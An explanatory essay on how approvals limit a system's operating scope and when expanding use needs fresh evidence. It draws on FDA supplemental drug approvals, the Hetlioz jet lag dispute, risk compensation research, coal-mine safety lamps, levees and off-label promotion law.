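# Recertification when a system's operating scope expands, from drug approvals to aircraft

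## What an approval covers, and why safeguards can widen use

In many industries, a company needs permission before it can sell or run a product that could hurt people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale, aviation authorities approve aircraft designs, and some governments issue permits for self-driving cars. A regulator examines evidence about a system in particular conditions, and its approval is limited to those conditions. A system's operating scope is the uses, users, conditions and scale that the approval or assessment covers.

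US drug law builds this limit into its basic definitions. The statutory definition of a "new drug" includes any drug not generally recognized as safe and effective "under the conditions prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the labeling", according to FindLaw's summary of a Supreme Court case about laetrile, a substance that terminally ill cancer patients wanted to obtain. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the Social Security Administration's text of *P.L. 75–717* (1938), uses almost the same words to set out what an abbreviated application for a new drug must contain. The judgment that a drug is safe and effective therefore applies to the drug under its labelled conditions of use.

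Regulators have a practical reason for this, since evidence from one setting can fail in another. On 4 June 1996 the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its first Ariane 5 rocket. Its inertial reference system, which measures the launcher's attitude and movements in space (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), had come from the older Ariane 4. Furniss, who covered the inquiry for *Flight International*, reported that the system had not been tested for the new launch environment. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996) traced the failure to a complete loss of guidance information 37 seconds after the main engine ignition sequence began, which it attributed to specification and design errors in the system's software. The development programme's extensive reviews and tests had not included adequate analysis or testing of that system.

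The setting can also differ because of the people in it. The randomized study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 participants, some of whom had help from an AI language model. Working alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. A more durable finding is that neither standard benchmarks of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted how the real participants would fare.

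### Changing a system and changing its use

After an approval, the system itself can change, as when a manufacturer rewrites a device's software or fits different engines to an aircraft. An unchanged system can also be used in new places, by new people, or far more often. Growth in volume is easy to overlook because each use looks like the ones before it. Recertification is a new decision, based on new evidence, that a system is acceptable after it or its operating scope has changed.

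A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a system, such as a filter, a monitor or a backup. Adding one changes the system, and also gives people an argument for widening its use, on the grounds that a safer system can be offered to more people in more places. That argument may be right, but it needs its own evidence. A test showing that a filter stops half of all harmful events among today's users doesn't establish how well the filter will work for different users, or how many users the system should have.

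### Risk compensation

Behaviour can change even when the formal scope does not. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made an activity safer or made it seem so. The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 evaluation of the vehicle safety standards that US regulators had issued in 1968. Peltzman proposed that drivers in safer cars would trade some of the safety for "driving intensity". *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, describes his results as since proven erroneous. The theory persisted, as did a related one called risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behaviour to hold risk at a preferred level. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) summarises both theories as predicting an equal and opposite response to any reduction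 in risk, but measured responses vary much more than that.

Drivers did take more risk with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, lent equipped cars to 40 Boston-area drivers for about four weeks. The drivers were significantly more likely to speed with the feature on (95%) than under manual control (77%). In 55 mph zones, where the effect was largest, those who sped went a little over 1 mph faster with the feature on than without it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which ran the study, estimated in *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) that this small increase raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, other things being equal. On that estimate, the feature would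 have to cut fatal-crash risk by about 9% in other ways to offset the added risk.

IIHS cites insurance claims and other research indicating that adaptive cruise control may lower crash risk, and the speeding study did not look at actual crashes. Some of the speeding could also come from the controls rather than a feeling of safety, because both cars let drivers raise the set speed in 5 mph steps at the touch of a button.

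Research on bicycle helmets, by contrast, gives little support to risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmet wearing is associated with riskier behaviour. Eighteen did not support the idea, three were mixed and two supported it. The two supportive studies came from a single laboratory, and one of them measured how closely motorists passed a cyclist, not how the cyclist behaved. Ten studies suggested that helmeted cyclists behave more safely than others, but cautious people may be more likely to buy helmets, which weakens many of these comparisons. Only three studies observed cyclists first without a helmet and then with one, and none of them supported risk compensation.

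Whether a safeguard appears to make people take more risks can depend on the setting of the study. Millest and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on face coverings during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no consistent evidence for or against this effect, known as risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, participants kept less distance from someone wearing a face covering. In five of six field experiments, distancing was either greater with face coverings or not significantly different.

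A safeguard's benefit also depends on how many people respond to it by taking more risks. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* summarises several mathematical models of circumcision's effect on HIV. In these models, the benefit across the population falls only a little if just circumcised men and their partners take more risks, but it shrinks substantially if risky behaviour rises among all adults, including those without the protection.

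### Total harm and harm per use

Risk compensation raises the harm from each use. Wider use can raise total harm even when nobody behaves any less carefully, because

total harm = amount of use × harm per use.

Suppose people use a system 100,000 times a year and one use in 10,000 causes harm, which makes 10 harms a year. A new safeguard halves the rate, but the operator cites it to justify tripling the use, so the total rises to 15 harms a year.

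| Situation | Uses per year | Harm per use | Harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Safeguard added, use unchanged | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| Safeguard added, use tripled | 300,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 15 |

In general, let *N* be the original amount of use and *r* the original harm per use, so that total harm starts at *Nr*. A safeguard that removes a share *e* of the harm per use leaves *r*(1 − *e*). If use then grows by a factor *g*, total harm becomes *gNr*(1 − *e*), which is more than *Nr* whenever

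*g* > 1/(1 − *e*).

If a safeguard halves the harm per use, total harm exceeds its original level once use more than doubles. If it removes 90%, use can grow tenfold before that happens, and if it removes 10%, use can grow by only about 11%. With risk compensation, where users respond by raising the remaining harm per use by a share *c*, the break-even factor falls to 1/[(1 − *e*)(1 + *c*)], where *e* is the share of harm per use the safeguard removes. With *e* at 50% and *c* at 10%, that factor is about 1.8.

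The formula also assumes that the added uses are as safe as the old ones. Suppose the extra 200,000 uses take place in harsher conditions, where one in 10,000 causes harm even with the safeguard. They add 20 harms to the 5 that remain from the original uses, for a total of 25.

A safeguard seems to have widened use in this way in British coal mines. In 1815, Humphry Davy and George Stephenson each developed a safety lamp that let miners work by flame with less danger of igniting firedamp, the methane that collects underground. The mining engineer John Buddle, in *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), told the House of Lords that the lamp had made explosions less common, but that average loss of life had stayed nearly the same over 34 years, with the lamp in use for scarcely half of them. He attributed this to owners now working dangerous mines "which we could not have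 possibly worked without it". Old collieries had also reopened.

In 1835 a House of Commons committee counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before safety lamps and 538 in the 18 years after, an increase of 20%, according to the Victorian history *Coal Mines Inspection*. The committee attributed the increase to greater output, more extensive workings and the opening of "fresh and more fiery seams". But James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east coalfield dropped steeply after 1815 and then declined gradually, apart from 1844, the year of a major explosion at Haswell colliery.

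These numbers are rough. The committee admitted that it lacked accurate information on deaths, and better record-keeping alone could have raised the later count. Demand for coal might have pushed miners into gassier seams even without the lamps, though Buddle thought not. The lamps were also faulty. When the committee had every known type tested in a London laboratory, gas exploded inside all but one. Still, both measures fit the formula, since harm per ton fell but total harm did not.

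Flood defences offer a modern parallel on a larger scale. Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees*, modelled rivers around the world with and without levees. The levees greatly reduced flooding behind them, but over four decades towns grew much faster on protected land than on unprotected land. Floods now affect about as many people behind levees as they did in earlier decades without levees. Town growth may also have led to levee building, since governments have good reason to build levees where towns are already growing. US evidence is less clear. Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, followed neighbourhoods for decades after the Flood Control Act of 1936 and found that house prices rose on protected land, while population density went up or down depending on the statistical specification.

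A higher total is not a sufficient reason to refuse wider use. The mines that reopened produced some of the best coal, and people who live behind a levee have homes near work. More use normally brings more benefit, and if the benefit of each use outweighs a 1-in-20,000 chance of harm, tripling use does more good than holding it down. But whether the expansion added harm depends on the baseline. If an operator halves the rate of harm and then doubles use, the total is back to 10 a year, no higher than before the safeguard. Without the expansion, it would have stayed at 5. The additional uses therefore account for the other 5 harms, and their benefits have to justify them. Those uses may also be worth less than the original ones, or endanger people who gain little from them.

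### Separating the safeguard from the permission

A rule might separate adding a safeguard from permission to use the system more widely. An operator could then install the safeguard at once, but the operating scope would stay the same until someone decided to extend it based on evidence about the wider use.

Economists have described a version of this problem. A 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, which Ouazad and Kahn cite, considers a flood plain where ideally nobody would build. Once houses stand there, protecting them with levees is worthwhile. Builders foresee this, so they build the houses and the government then builds the levees. Announcing that there will be no levees doesn't stop them, because nobody believes it. A separate law against building houses there would. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a policymaker who cannot make binding commitments builds a much larger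 levee system and draws three to four times as many people into the flood plain than one who can. Use can therefore expand because people expect a safeguard, and a rule that separates the decision to expand use from the decision to add safeguards has to be one that people expect to hold.

Existing approval regimes contain parts of such a rule, but they differ in four elements. The first is how they describe the operating scope. Drug regulators use indications, each a disease or condition in a stated group of patients, while the aviation rules known as ETOPS limit how far an aircraft may fly from a usable airport. Whether an outsider can tell that a use has left the scope depends on the wording. The second is what triggers a review, including whether growth in the amount of use ever does. The third is what evidence is needed, since some regimes may accept an extrapolation from the old conditions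 while others require data from the new ones. The fourth is who decides, which could be a regulator, an outside assessor or the company that wants to expand. A proposal to require an expansion review before an AI system is used more widely has to settle all four.

In the early coal mines, no document stated which seams a safety lamp made fit to work, and owners could open a more dangerous seam without review or evidence. In 1839, after an explosion killed 51 people at a nearby colliery, South Shields residents formed a committee to investigate. The committee found it surprising that the country left its mines "without organisation, or even supervision of the State", and recommended government inspection.

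## Evidence for adding a new use to an approved drug

To add a use to a drug's label, usually a new indication, a company sends the FDA a supplemental application, a request to change an existing approval. The company can rely on what the FDA already knows about how the drug is made and how the body handles it, but it must show that the drug works for the new use.

### How a supplemental application works

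In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA asks companies to discuss their evidence plans early, no later than the end of phase 2. Phase 2 trials are mid-sized trials that explore doses and look for early signs of benefit. The company then runs its main trials and submits the results with a proposed new label.

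The label's wording determines what the evidence must cover. If the label would tell patients to take a drug for several nights, a single-night trial does not fully cover that use. FDA reviewers check the design, conduct and analysis of the trials, then weigh the drug's benefits against its risks under the conditions the label describes. They must do this again for each new use, because a side effect that is acceptable in a cancer drug may be unacceptable in a treatment for jet lag.

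If the FDA approves the new use, it sends an approval letter with the agreed label. The new disease and patient group go into the indications section, and other sections gain any dosing instructions, warnings and trial results the new use needs. The earlier uses stay on the label. Companies also use supplements for much smaller changes. In 2026 Vanda Pharmaceuticals needed one to sell its sleep drug Hetlioz in blister packs of three, and the FDA approved it and gave the company 14 days to file the label's contents electronically.

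If the FDA does not approve the new use, it sends a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies and, where possible, suggests remedies. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing, for which it has to point to specific facts that are in real dispute. It can also appeal to more senior FDA officials.

A change to the label triggers this review. A company can sell ten times as much of a drug for its approved use without filing a supplement, and doctors can prescribe the drug off-label, for uses that the FDA has never reviewed.

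### The legal standard

A new use must meet the same legal standard as a first approval, "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. This evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and it must allow such experts to conclude fairly that the drug will have its claimed effect under the labelled conditions. Since 1997, the law has also let the FDA accept one such investigation together with "confirmatory evidence", or other information that supports the result.

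An adequate and well-controlled trial is one that can separate the drug's effect from other causes of real or apparent improvement. Many people recover without treatment, some improve because they expect to, and researchers who know who got the drug may rate those patients' progress more favourably. Under its regulations, the FDA therefore considers how a trial chose its comparison group, assigned patients to treatment, limited bias, measured results and analysed them.

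Trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison, which can be a placebo, another dose, no treatment or an existing drug. A trial that shows the drug is better than its comparison generally gives strong evidence. A trial that shows only that it is not much worse than an existing drug is harder to interpret, because both drugs may have been ineffective in that trial. Researchers can also compare treated patients with similar people outside the trial, but the FDA warns that differences between the two groups can look like an effect of the drug. It gives more weight to such comparisons when the course of the disease is well known and the effect is very large.

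A well-designed trial can still fail the standard if researchers run it badly. The draft guidance gives the example of a blinded trial, in which patients are not supposed to know what they are taking, but an effect of the drug reveals it to them. If the main measure is how far patients can walk in six minutes, those who know they got the drug may try harder.

Some trials measure how patients feel, function or survive, while others use a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result, meant to predict those outcomes. The FDA prefers direct measures where they are feasible and asks companies that use a surrogate to justify it scientifically.

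### How earlier trials count towards a new use

Evidence from an earlier use can reduce the number of new trials a company needs. The draft guidance describes an application that combines one adequate and well-controlled trial in the new indication with the trials behind an earlier approval for a closely related indication. To decide whether two indications are close enough, the FDA compares the underlying biology of the diseases, how the drug acts in each, and the measures of benefit.

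One example is a cancer drug approved for patients whose tumours had resisted other treatments, which its maker now wants to offer as a first treatment for the same cancer. Another is an antibiotic approved for infections in one part of the body, which its maker wants to offer for infections caused by similar bacteria in another part. In both cases, before the new trial begins, the earlier trials already give good reason to expect the drug to work.

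A positive trial result is more convincing when the drug was already likely to work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs for new uses and 100 of them work. Each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance, the usual statistical threshold, of passing one that doesn't. The trials will correctly pass 90 drugs and wrongly pass about 22, so about 20% of the positive results will be false. If 500 of the drugs work, the trials will correctly pass 450 and wrongly pass about 12, so fewer than 3% of the positive results will be false.

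In general, if *p* is the share of tested drugs that work, *w* is the chance of detecting one that works and *α* is the chance of passing one that doesn't, then

share of positive results that are false = *α*(1 − *p*) / [*α*(1 − *p*) + *wp*].

Trials in a closely related disease raise *p*, the probability that the drug works for the new use before it is tested for that use. A second trial of the new use instead reduces false positives, because an ineffective drug would have to pass twice. If only 100 of 1,000 drugs were effective, requiring two independent trials would cut the share of passing drugs that are ineffective from about 20% to under 1%.

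These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows *p* for a real group of drugs, and they cover only errors due to chance. They still show why it matters how similar the two diseases are. If a company overstates the similarity, it overstates *p*, and its single trial is less convincing than it seems.

When no closely related trials exist, the draft guidance sets a higher standard for the single trial. The trial should normally enrol a broad group of patients at several sites and measure an important outcome, such as death or irreversible harm. Its results should also be consistent across secondary measures and groups of patients. Early-phase research may then be enough as confirmatory evidence. If the FDA has little prior reason to expect the drug to work, it may also want a stricter statistical threshold than 2.5%.

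#### When no new effectiveness trial is needed

Section IV.C of the draft lets some companies extend an approval to a new population, dose, dosing schedule, route of administration or dosage form without another adequate and well-controlled trial, where science and law allow. A drug that works in adults may be approved for children if the course of the disease, the drug's behavior in the body and the response to treatment are similar in both. For a new dose or a new form, such as a liquid in place of a capsule, the company can show that the drug reaches similar levels in the body over time, or that any differences shouldn't affect how well it works.

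The company may still need new safety data. Even at the right dose, a drug that works in children as it does in adults may cause a side effect that adults do not have.

| Proposed change | New evidence of effectiveness | Earlier evidence that can count |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related indication | Usually one trial in the new indication | Trials behind the earlier approval |
| Indication with no close relative | One highly persuasive trial, or more than one trial | Early-phase research |
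| Adult drug for children | Sometimes no new effectiveness trial | Adult trials, if disease, drug behaviour and response are similar |
| New dose, route or form | Sometimes no new effectiveness trial | Original trials, with evidence on drug levels in the body |

Much of this was already in the FDA's 1998 guidance, *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which let companies extend earlier findings to new populations and dosage forms, and let trials in related diseases support a single new trial. The 2026 draft will replace the 1998 guidance once the FDA finalises it. In late August 2026, the FDA's website still listed it as a draft that was not for implementation. Even a final version would be advisory, so companies could propose other ways to meet the legal standard.

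### One trial as the default

For decades the FDA generally expected two adequate and well-controlled trials, although it made many exceptions. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the agency's default. They noted that most approvals in cancer and some other fields already rested on single trials.

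They agree that a second trial guards against chance. They calculate that if a company tests an inert substance, requiring two successful trials instead of one cuts the probability of a false success from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that companies now seldom test drugs without reason to expect them to work. Researchers often know how a drug acts and can check whether it changes the biology of the disease, so a second trial is only one of several ways to gain confidence in a result.

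They also point out that a main trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. They think cheaper development would weaken one of the industry's arguments for high prices, which is a more modest claim than saying prices would fall.

The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and its effect was so large that deaths in national cancer statistics later fell as doctors adopted it. Few drugs are like imatinib, though. When a drug has a modest benefit, a mistake is harder to see in national statistics, and a second trial is more likely to change the decision.

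Prasad and Makary reject the criticism that the FDA is lowering its standards, arguing that the agency also approved ineffective and unsafe drugs under the two-trial rule. They write that two trials can both be wrong if they use a poor comparison group or a dubious measure, and that reviewers could scrutinise a single trial more closely. They are right about flawed trials, but this is a reason to design better trials and does not show that one good trial is as informative as two. The article gives no data to support their prediction about closer scrutiny.

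According to the FDA's own draft, a second trial can help because two trials with different designs are less likely to share a hidden flaw and together can cover more of the patients who will take the drug. The draft's example is a diabetes drug tested in one trial on people who rely on diet and exercise, and in another on people who already take two or three medicines.

The draft also treats confirmatory evidence more cautiously than the February article, in which Prasad and Makary list mechanistic science and animal studies among the kinds of evidence that can count as confirmatory. In the draft, strong confirmatory evidence generally comes from other adequate and well-controlled trials, in related diseases or of related drugs. The draft mentions evidence about mechanism mainly as an example of flexibility, such as when a drug corrects the single genetic defect that causes a disease.

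The new default may make less difference for supplemental applications than for new drugs, because companies could already combine one trial with evidence from a related use. It makes more difference when the new use is for a disease unlike the one the drug is already approved to treat. Prasad and Makary say the FDA may still ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism is unclear, if the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or if the trial has another weakness.

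### Hetlioz and jet lag

Hetlioz (tasimelteon) shows how hard it can be to extend a drug's approval to a disorder that seems similar. The FDA approved it in January 2014 for non-24-hour sleep-wake disorder, in which a person's body clock drifts out of step with the day. In October 2018 its maker, Vanda, applied to add jet lag disorder, which also comes from a mismatch between the body clock and local time.

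Vanda relied mainly on two trials in healthy volunteers. The researchers moved the volunteers' bedtimes earlier, as happens after an eastward flight, and gave them a single dose. Indian Pharma Post's *FDA rejects Vanda's jet lag drug in current form* (2026) gives the shifts as five and eight hours. Study 3101 measured how long volunteers took to fall into steady sleep, and Study 3107 measured how much they slept in the first two-thirds of the night. By Vanda's figures, people who took the drug in Study 3107 slept about an hour longer over that period than people who took a placebo.

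#### The 2019 refusal

In August 2019, ten months after Vanda applied to add a new use for HETLIOZ, the FDA refused the application. The agency's *Proposal To Refuse To Approve a New Drug Application Supplement for HETLIOZ* (2022) lists eight deficiencies, most of which concern differences between the trials and the proposed use.

- **The disorder.** A diagnosis of jet lag disorder requires poor sleep or daytime sleepiness after a flight across at least two time zones, along with impaired functioning, malaise or physical symptoms such as stomach trouble. Each main trial focused on one sleep problem. Vanda also submitted a driving study, but its volunteers had not had their sleep shifted.
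- **The measures.** The FDA said Vanda had not shown how one night's sleep measurements captured the sleep problems of jet lag. Vanda had also not planned its analysis of volunteers' own reports in a way that controlled the risk of a chance finding, and it lacked baseline sleep recordings to show how each volunteer reacted to the shift.
- **The dosing.** The proposed label told travellers to take the drug for one or more nights, depending on the trip. The trials tested a single dose, so they could not show whether repeated doses worked or which night was best.
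- **The direction of travel.** The trials imitated only eastward flights, while the label would have covered westward ones too.

The FDA asked for at least one more adequate and well-controlled trial. Vanda appealed twice within the agency and lost both times. Billy Dunn, who decided the first appeal in 2020, said the only Vanda study to enroll people with a history of jet lag disorder was a small phase 2 study with weaknesses in its design. Mary Thanh Hai, who decided the second, said the FDA had given Vanda very clear advice about which people to study and what to measure.

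A narrower application might have fared better. The FDA said that good evidence on some symptoms of a condition can support an indication limited to those symptoms. Vanda did not ask it to consider insomnia and daytime sleepiness in jet lag until after the refusal, and the FDA ruled that the request came too late for the appeal.

#### The court ruling and the second refusal

Vanda asked for a formal hearing in July 2022. BioSpace's *Vanda Slides After FDA Again Rejects Hetlioz For Jet Lag* reports that in January 2024 a judge ordered the FDA either to resolve the application or to grant a hearing. The FDA then refused the application without a hearing, and Vanda went to the federal appeals court in Washington.

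The court ruled largely on procedure in August 2025. Judge Garcia (2025) wrote that the FDA may refuse a drug without a hearing if no important facts are truly in dispute, but that it should not have done so on this record. The ruling did not approve the drug. It could affect other companies, because the FDA has often denied hearing requests this way. Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) says the decision could set off an "avalanche" of challenges.

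According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *VNDA Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the FDA agreed in October 2025 to review the company's application again by 7 January 2026 and to consider narrower indications related to sleep.

That January, the FDA again refused to approve Hetlioz for jet lag. According to Vanda, the agency accepted that the trials had shown positive effects but said that shifting people's bedtimes was not "sufficiently analogous to actual jet travel" (quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Vanda's shares drop after 2nd FDA rejection for Hetlioz in jet lag*). Vanda strongly disputed this reasoning. Fierce Pharma's *FDA answers Vanda's yearslong call for public hearing on unsuccessful jet lag* reports that the company promised to pursue "all appropriate avenues".

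Vanda has a reasonable case for its method. The FDA itself describes jet lag disorder as a mismatch between the body clock and local time, and moving people's bedtimes creates that mismatch. Researchers can give everyone the same shift in a laboratory and record their sleep precisely, while real travellers differ in their routes, seats and how much they drink. But people would take the drug after real flights, and the diagnosis requires a flight. A trial in travellers would answer the FDA's latest objection, but it would also need to follow them for several days and measure how they function to answer the main objections from 2019.

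The 2026 draft guidance would probably not have led to approval, because the FDA's main complaint was that Vanda did not have an adequate trial in jet lag. Vanda could argue that jet lag and non-24-hour disorder are closely related, since both involve the body clock, and that its earlier trials should therefore count. But those trials could only support an adequate trial in jet lag. The February default might not help much either, since Prasad and Makary single out short-term outcomes as a reason to ask for more trials.

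#### The hearing

On 2 March 2026 the FDA granted the hearing that Vanda had sought since 2022. The presiding officer will issue an initial decision after the hearing, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Hearing to Review Expanded Jet Lag Treatment Refusal*. In June, the FDA's notice *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Grant of Hearing Request Regarding a Proposal To Refuse* (2026) scheduled a preliminary conference for 20 July and required the parties to disclose their data by 3 August.

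Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) said in August that it expected a five-day hearing before an administrative law judge in December 2026, more than eight years after it applied. Vanda is also challenging the FDA in two court cases, one over free speech and the other over how the agency organises its drug reviews. Law360's *Judge Says Vanda-FDA Appointments Fight Likely Ripe* reports that a federal judge in the second case thought the court could probably hear the challenge but wondered whether a recent Supreme Court decision might defeat it.

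In December 2020 the FDA approved a liquid form of tasimelteon for another use, treating disturbed nighttime sleep in children with Smith-Magenis syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. That indication covers one symptom in one group of patients, which is a narrower claim than treating jet lag disorder as a whole.

### The evidence behind approved supplements

In *Characteristics of efficacy evidence supporting approval of supplemental indications for prescription drugs in United States, 2005-14*, Wang and Kesselheim (2015) reviewed 295 supplements that the FDA approved. They divided them into new indications, modified indications and expansions to new patient groups, and examined the efficacy evidence for each type.

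| Type of supplement | Trials compared the drug with another active treatment | Trials measured clinical outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| New indication | 30% | 32% |
| Modified indication | 51% | 30% |
| New patient group | 11% | 22% |

Expansions to new patient groups had the least evidence of both kinds. Nearly all of them extended a drug to children, for whom the FDA can rely partly on adult trials. The low figures may therefore reflect a deliberate choice to apply adult findings to children. Whether that choice was sound depends on how closely children's disease and response to the drug matched those of adults. In all three categories of expansion, most approvals relied on surrogate measures or other outcomes that did not directly show clinical benefit.

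Dhodapkar and colleagues (2021) found that the number and design of supporting trials varied among the supplemental indications the FDA approved from 2017 to 2019. An average for all supplements can therefore hide large differences between them.

Vokinger and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic value of first versus supplemental indications of drugs in US and Europe (2011-20)*, compared how much drugs help patients in their first approved use and in uses added later. They used ratings from French and German health authorities, which judge how much a drug adds to existing treatment. Among FDA-approved uses that these authorities had rated, 41% of first uses had high therapeutic value, compared with 34% of added uses. For European approvals, the figures were 47% and 36%.

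That gap does not prove that later indications rest on weaker evidence, because trials of any quality can find a large or small benefit over existing treatments. Companies may also pursue a drug's most promising use first, which would lower the value of later uses even if the FDA held every trial to the same standard. Ratings were also missing for nearly half of the later US indications in the Vokinger study, and the unrated uses may differ from the rest. Wang and Kesselheim's figures bear more directly on evidence, but they compare kinds of supplement with one another, not with first approvals.

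## Prescribing and promoting drugs outside the approved uses

Doctors can prescribe a drug off-label for a use that the FDA has refused to add to its label. Off-label use also includes prescribing to patient groups or at doses outside the label, and using devices for unapproved purposes. US law expressly protects a practitioner's authority to prescribe any legally marketed device "for any condition or disease", and the FDA leaves most drug prescribing to doctors too. The narrow exceptions include the rules on controlled substances, state licensing requirements and a federal ban on distributing human growth hormone for unapproved uses.

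The requirement for new evidence therefore mainly restricts what a manufacturer can say about its product. Doctors can prescribe Hetlioz for jet lag even though the FDA has twice refused to approve that use, but its manufacturer, Vanda, cannot advertise it for jet lag without legal risk.

### How promotion becomes an offence

No federal statute directly forbids a company to promote an off-label use. Prosecutors reach that result through the idea of "intended use". The law firm Steptoe and Judge Lipez (2023), in *United States of America v. William Facteau*, set out the steps:

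1. The FDA approves a drug, or clears a device, for stated uses.
2. The company promotes it for another use. Intended use depends on the seller's "objective intent", which a court can infer from labels, advertisements, sales talk and the circumstances of sale. The promoted use can therefore become an intended use.
3. The company has no approval for that use. In the government's view, a drug sold for it is an unapproved new drug.
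4. The drug's label also lacks adequate directions for the promoted use, which makes the drug "misbranded". A device is misbranded if its maker failed to notify the FDA of a major change in intended use. It can also be "adulterated", which in this context means that it lacks a required approval and has nothing to do with contamination.
5. Shipping a misbranded or adulterated product across state lines is a crime. It is a misdemeanour even if the seller meant no harm, and a felony if the seller intended to defraud or mislead.

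Under this theory, the company commits the crime by shipping the drug, and its statements are evidence of the use it intended. In 2021 the FDA amended its regulations to clarify that a company does not intend a use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe the product for it. A company can therefore knowingly earn most of a drug's revenue from off-label use without committing an offence.

### Free speech in the courts

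Companies have argued for three decades that this theory punishes truthful speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Washington Legal Foundation v. Friedman* (1998), a free-market legal group challenged FDA policies that restricted what companies could send doctors about off-label uses, including journal articles and textbooks, and how they could influence medical education courses. A federal judge in Washington found the restrictions broader than the Constitution allowed and barred the FDA from enforcing much of them. The agency could still require a company to disclose its financial interest and that the use was unapproved.

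On appeal, the FDA said its policies did not ban anything by themselves and only described a "safe harbour", meaning conduct that it would not use against a company. That left the appeals court with nothing to decide, so in 2000 it vacated the earlier ruling as moot. Companies could no longer rely on that ruling as precedent, and the FDA kept its theory of intended use.

The next major case concerned Alfred Caronia, who sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative approved for symptoms of narcolepsy. A doctor working with investigators recorded him discussing its use for other conditions, including fibromyalgia. A jury convicted Caronia of a misdemeanour, but in *United States v. Caronia* (2012) the federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction by two votes to one. Prosecutors had relied solely on Caronia's statements to prove guilt, and the trial judge had told jurors that sales representatives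 may not promote off-label uses. The majority concluded that the government had prosecuted Caronia for his speech.

Citeline's *Off-Label Enforcement, Not Promotion, May See First Changes After Free Speech Ruling* called the decision a watershed. But the majority accepted that speech can be evidence of intended use, and said only that prosecutors had not used it that way in this case. Judge Livingston dissented because she thought they had used it that way, and she wondered whether any prosecution could rely on promotional speech under the majority's rule.

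*Amarin v. FDA* (2015) extended *Caronia*'s protection to a company that sued before it was charged. Amarin made Vascepa, a fish-oil drug that the FDA had approved for people with very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. A trial showed that it also lowered triglycerides in people with less extreme levels who were already taking statins. The FDA refused to add that use because other studies had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevented heart attacks.

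Amarin wanted to tell doctors about the trial anyway, and a federal judge in New York sided with the company. The FDA argued that the Caronia ruling was limited to its own facts. The judge disagreed, writing that truthful speech about an off-label use "cannot be the act upon which an action for misbranding is based" (quoted in FDLI's *U.S. v. Facteau*). The ruling came from a trial court, so it did not bind other judges. It protected Amarin only while its statements were truthful and not misleading. The FDA settled in 2016. Amarin was already running a larger trial that counted heart attacks and strokes, and after that trial succeeded, the FDA added a cardiovascular use to the label in 2019.

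#### The Facteau case

The government did better against two executives of Acclarent, which made devices for treating sinus disease. Acclarent designed a small perforated balloon, called Stratus, to sit in a sinus and release a steroid over about two weeks. It told the FDA that Stratus was a saline-filled spacer to keep a passage open after surgery, and the FDA cleared it for that use in 2006. Acclarent's advisers understood that saline would run straight out, because the company had sized the pores for the much thicker steroid.

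Acclarent planned to seek clearance for the steroid later. In 2007 the FDA refused to let it add "other therapeutic agent" to the instructions without a new submission. Acclarent then tried to gather clinical evidence. Its first study stopped when the FDA found that the study posed a significant risk to patients, and a second stopped after reports of adverse events. Acclarent was already selling Stratus by then, and it never applied for clearance for the steroid use. Sales representatives learned to ask leading questions so that surgeons would ask about steroids. In training sessions, surgeons practised with the real steroid or with coffee creamer, which looks like it. Stratus brought in $33.5 million from 2008 to 2011.

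In 2016 a jury convicted William Facteau, the former chief executive, and Patrick Fabian, the former head of sales, of ten misdemeanours each. It acquitted them of conspiracy and fraud, and found that they had not intended to mislead anyone. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000. According to Tyler, in *U.S. v. Facteau*, the verdict followed a string of government losses over more than fifteen years.

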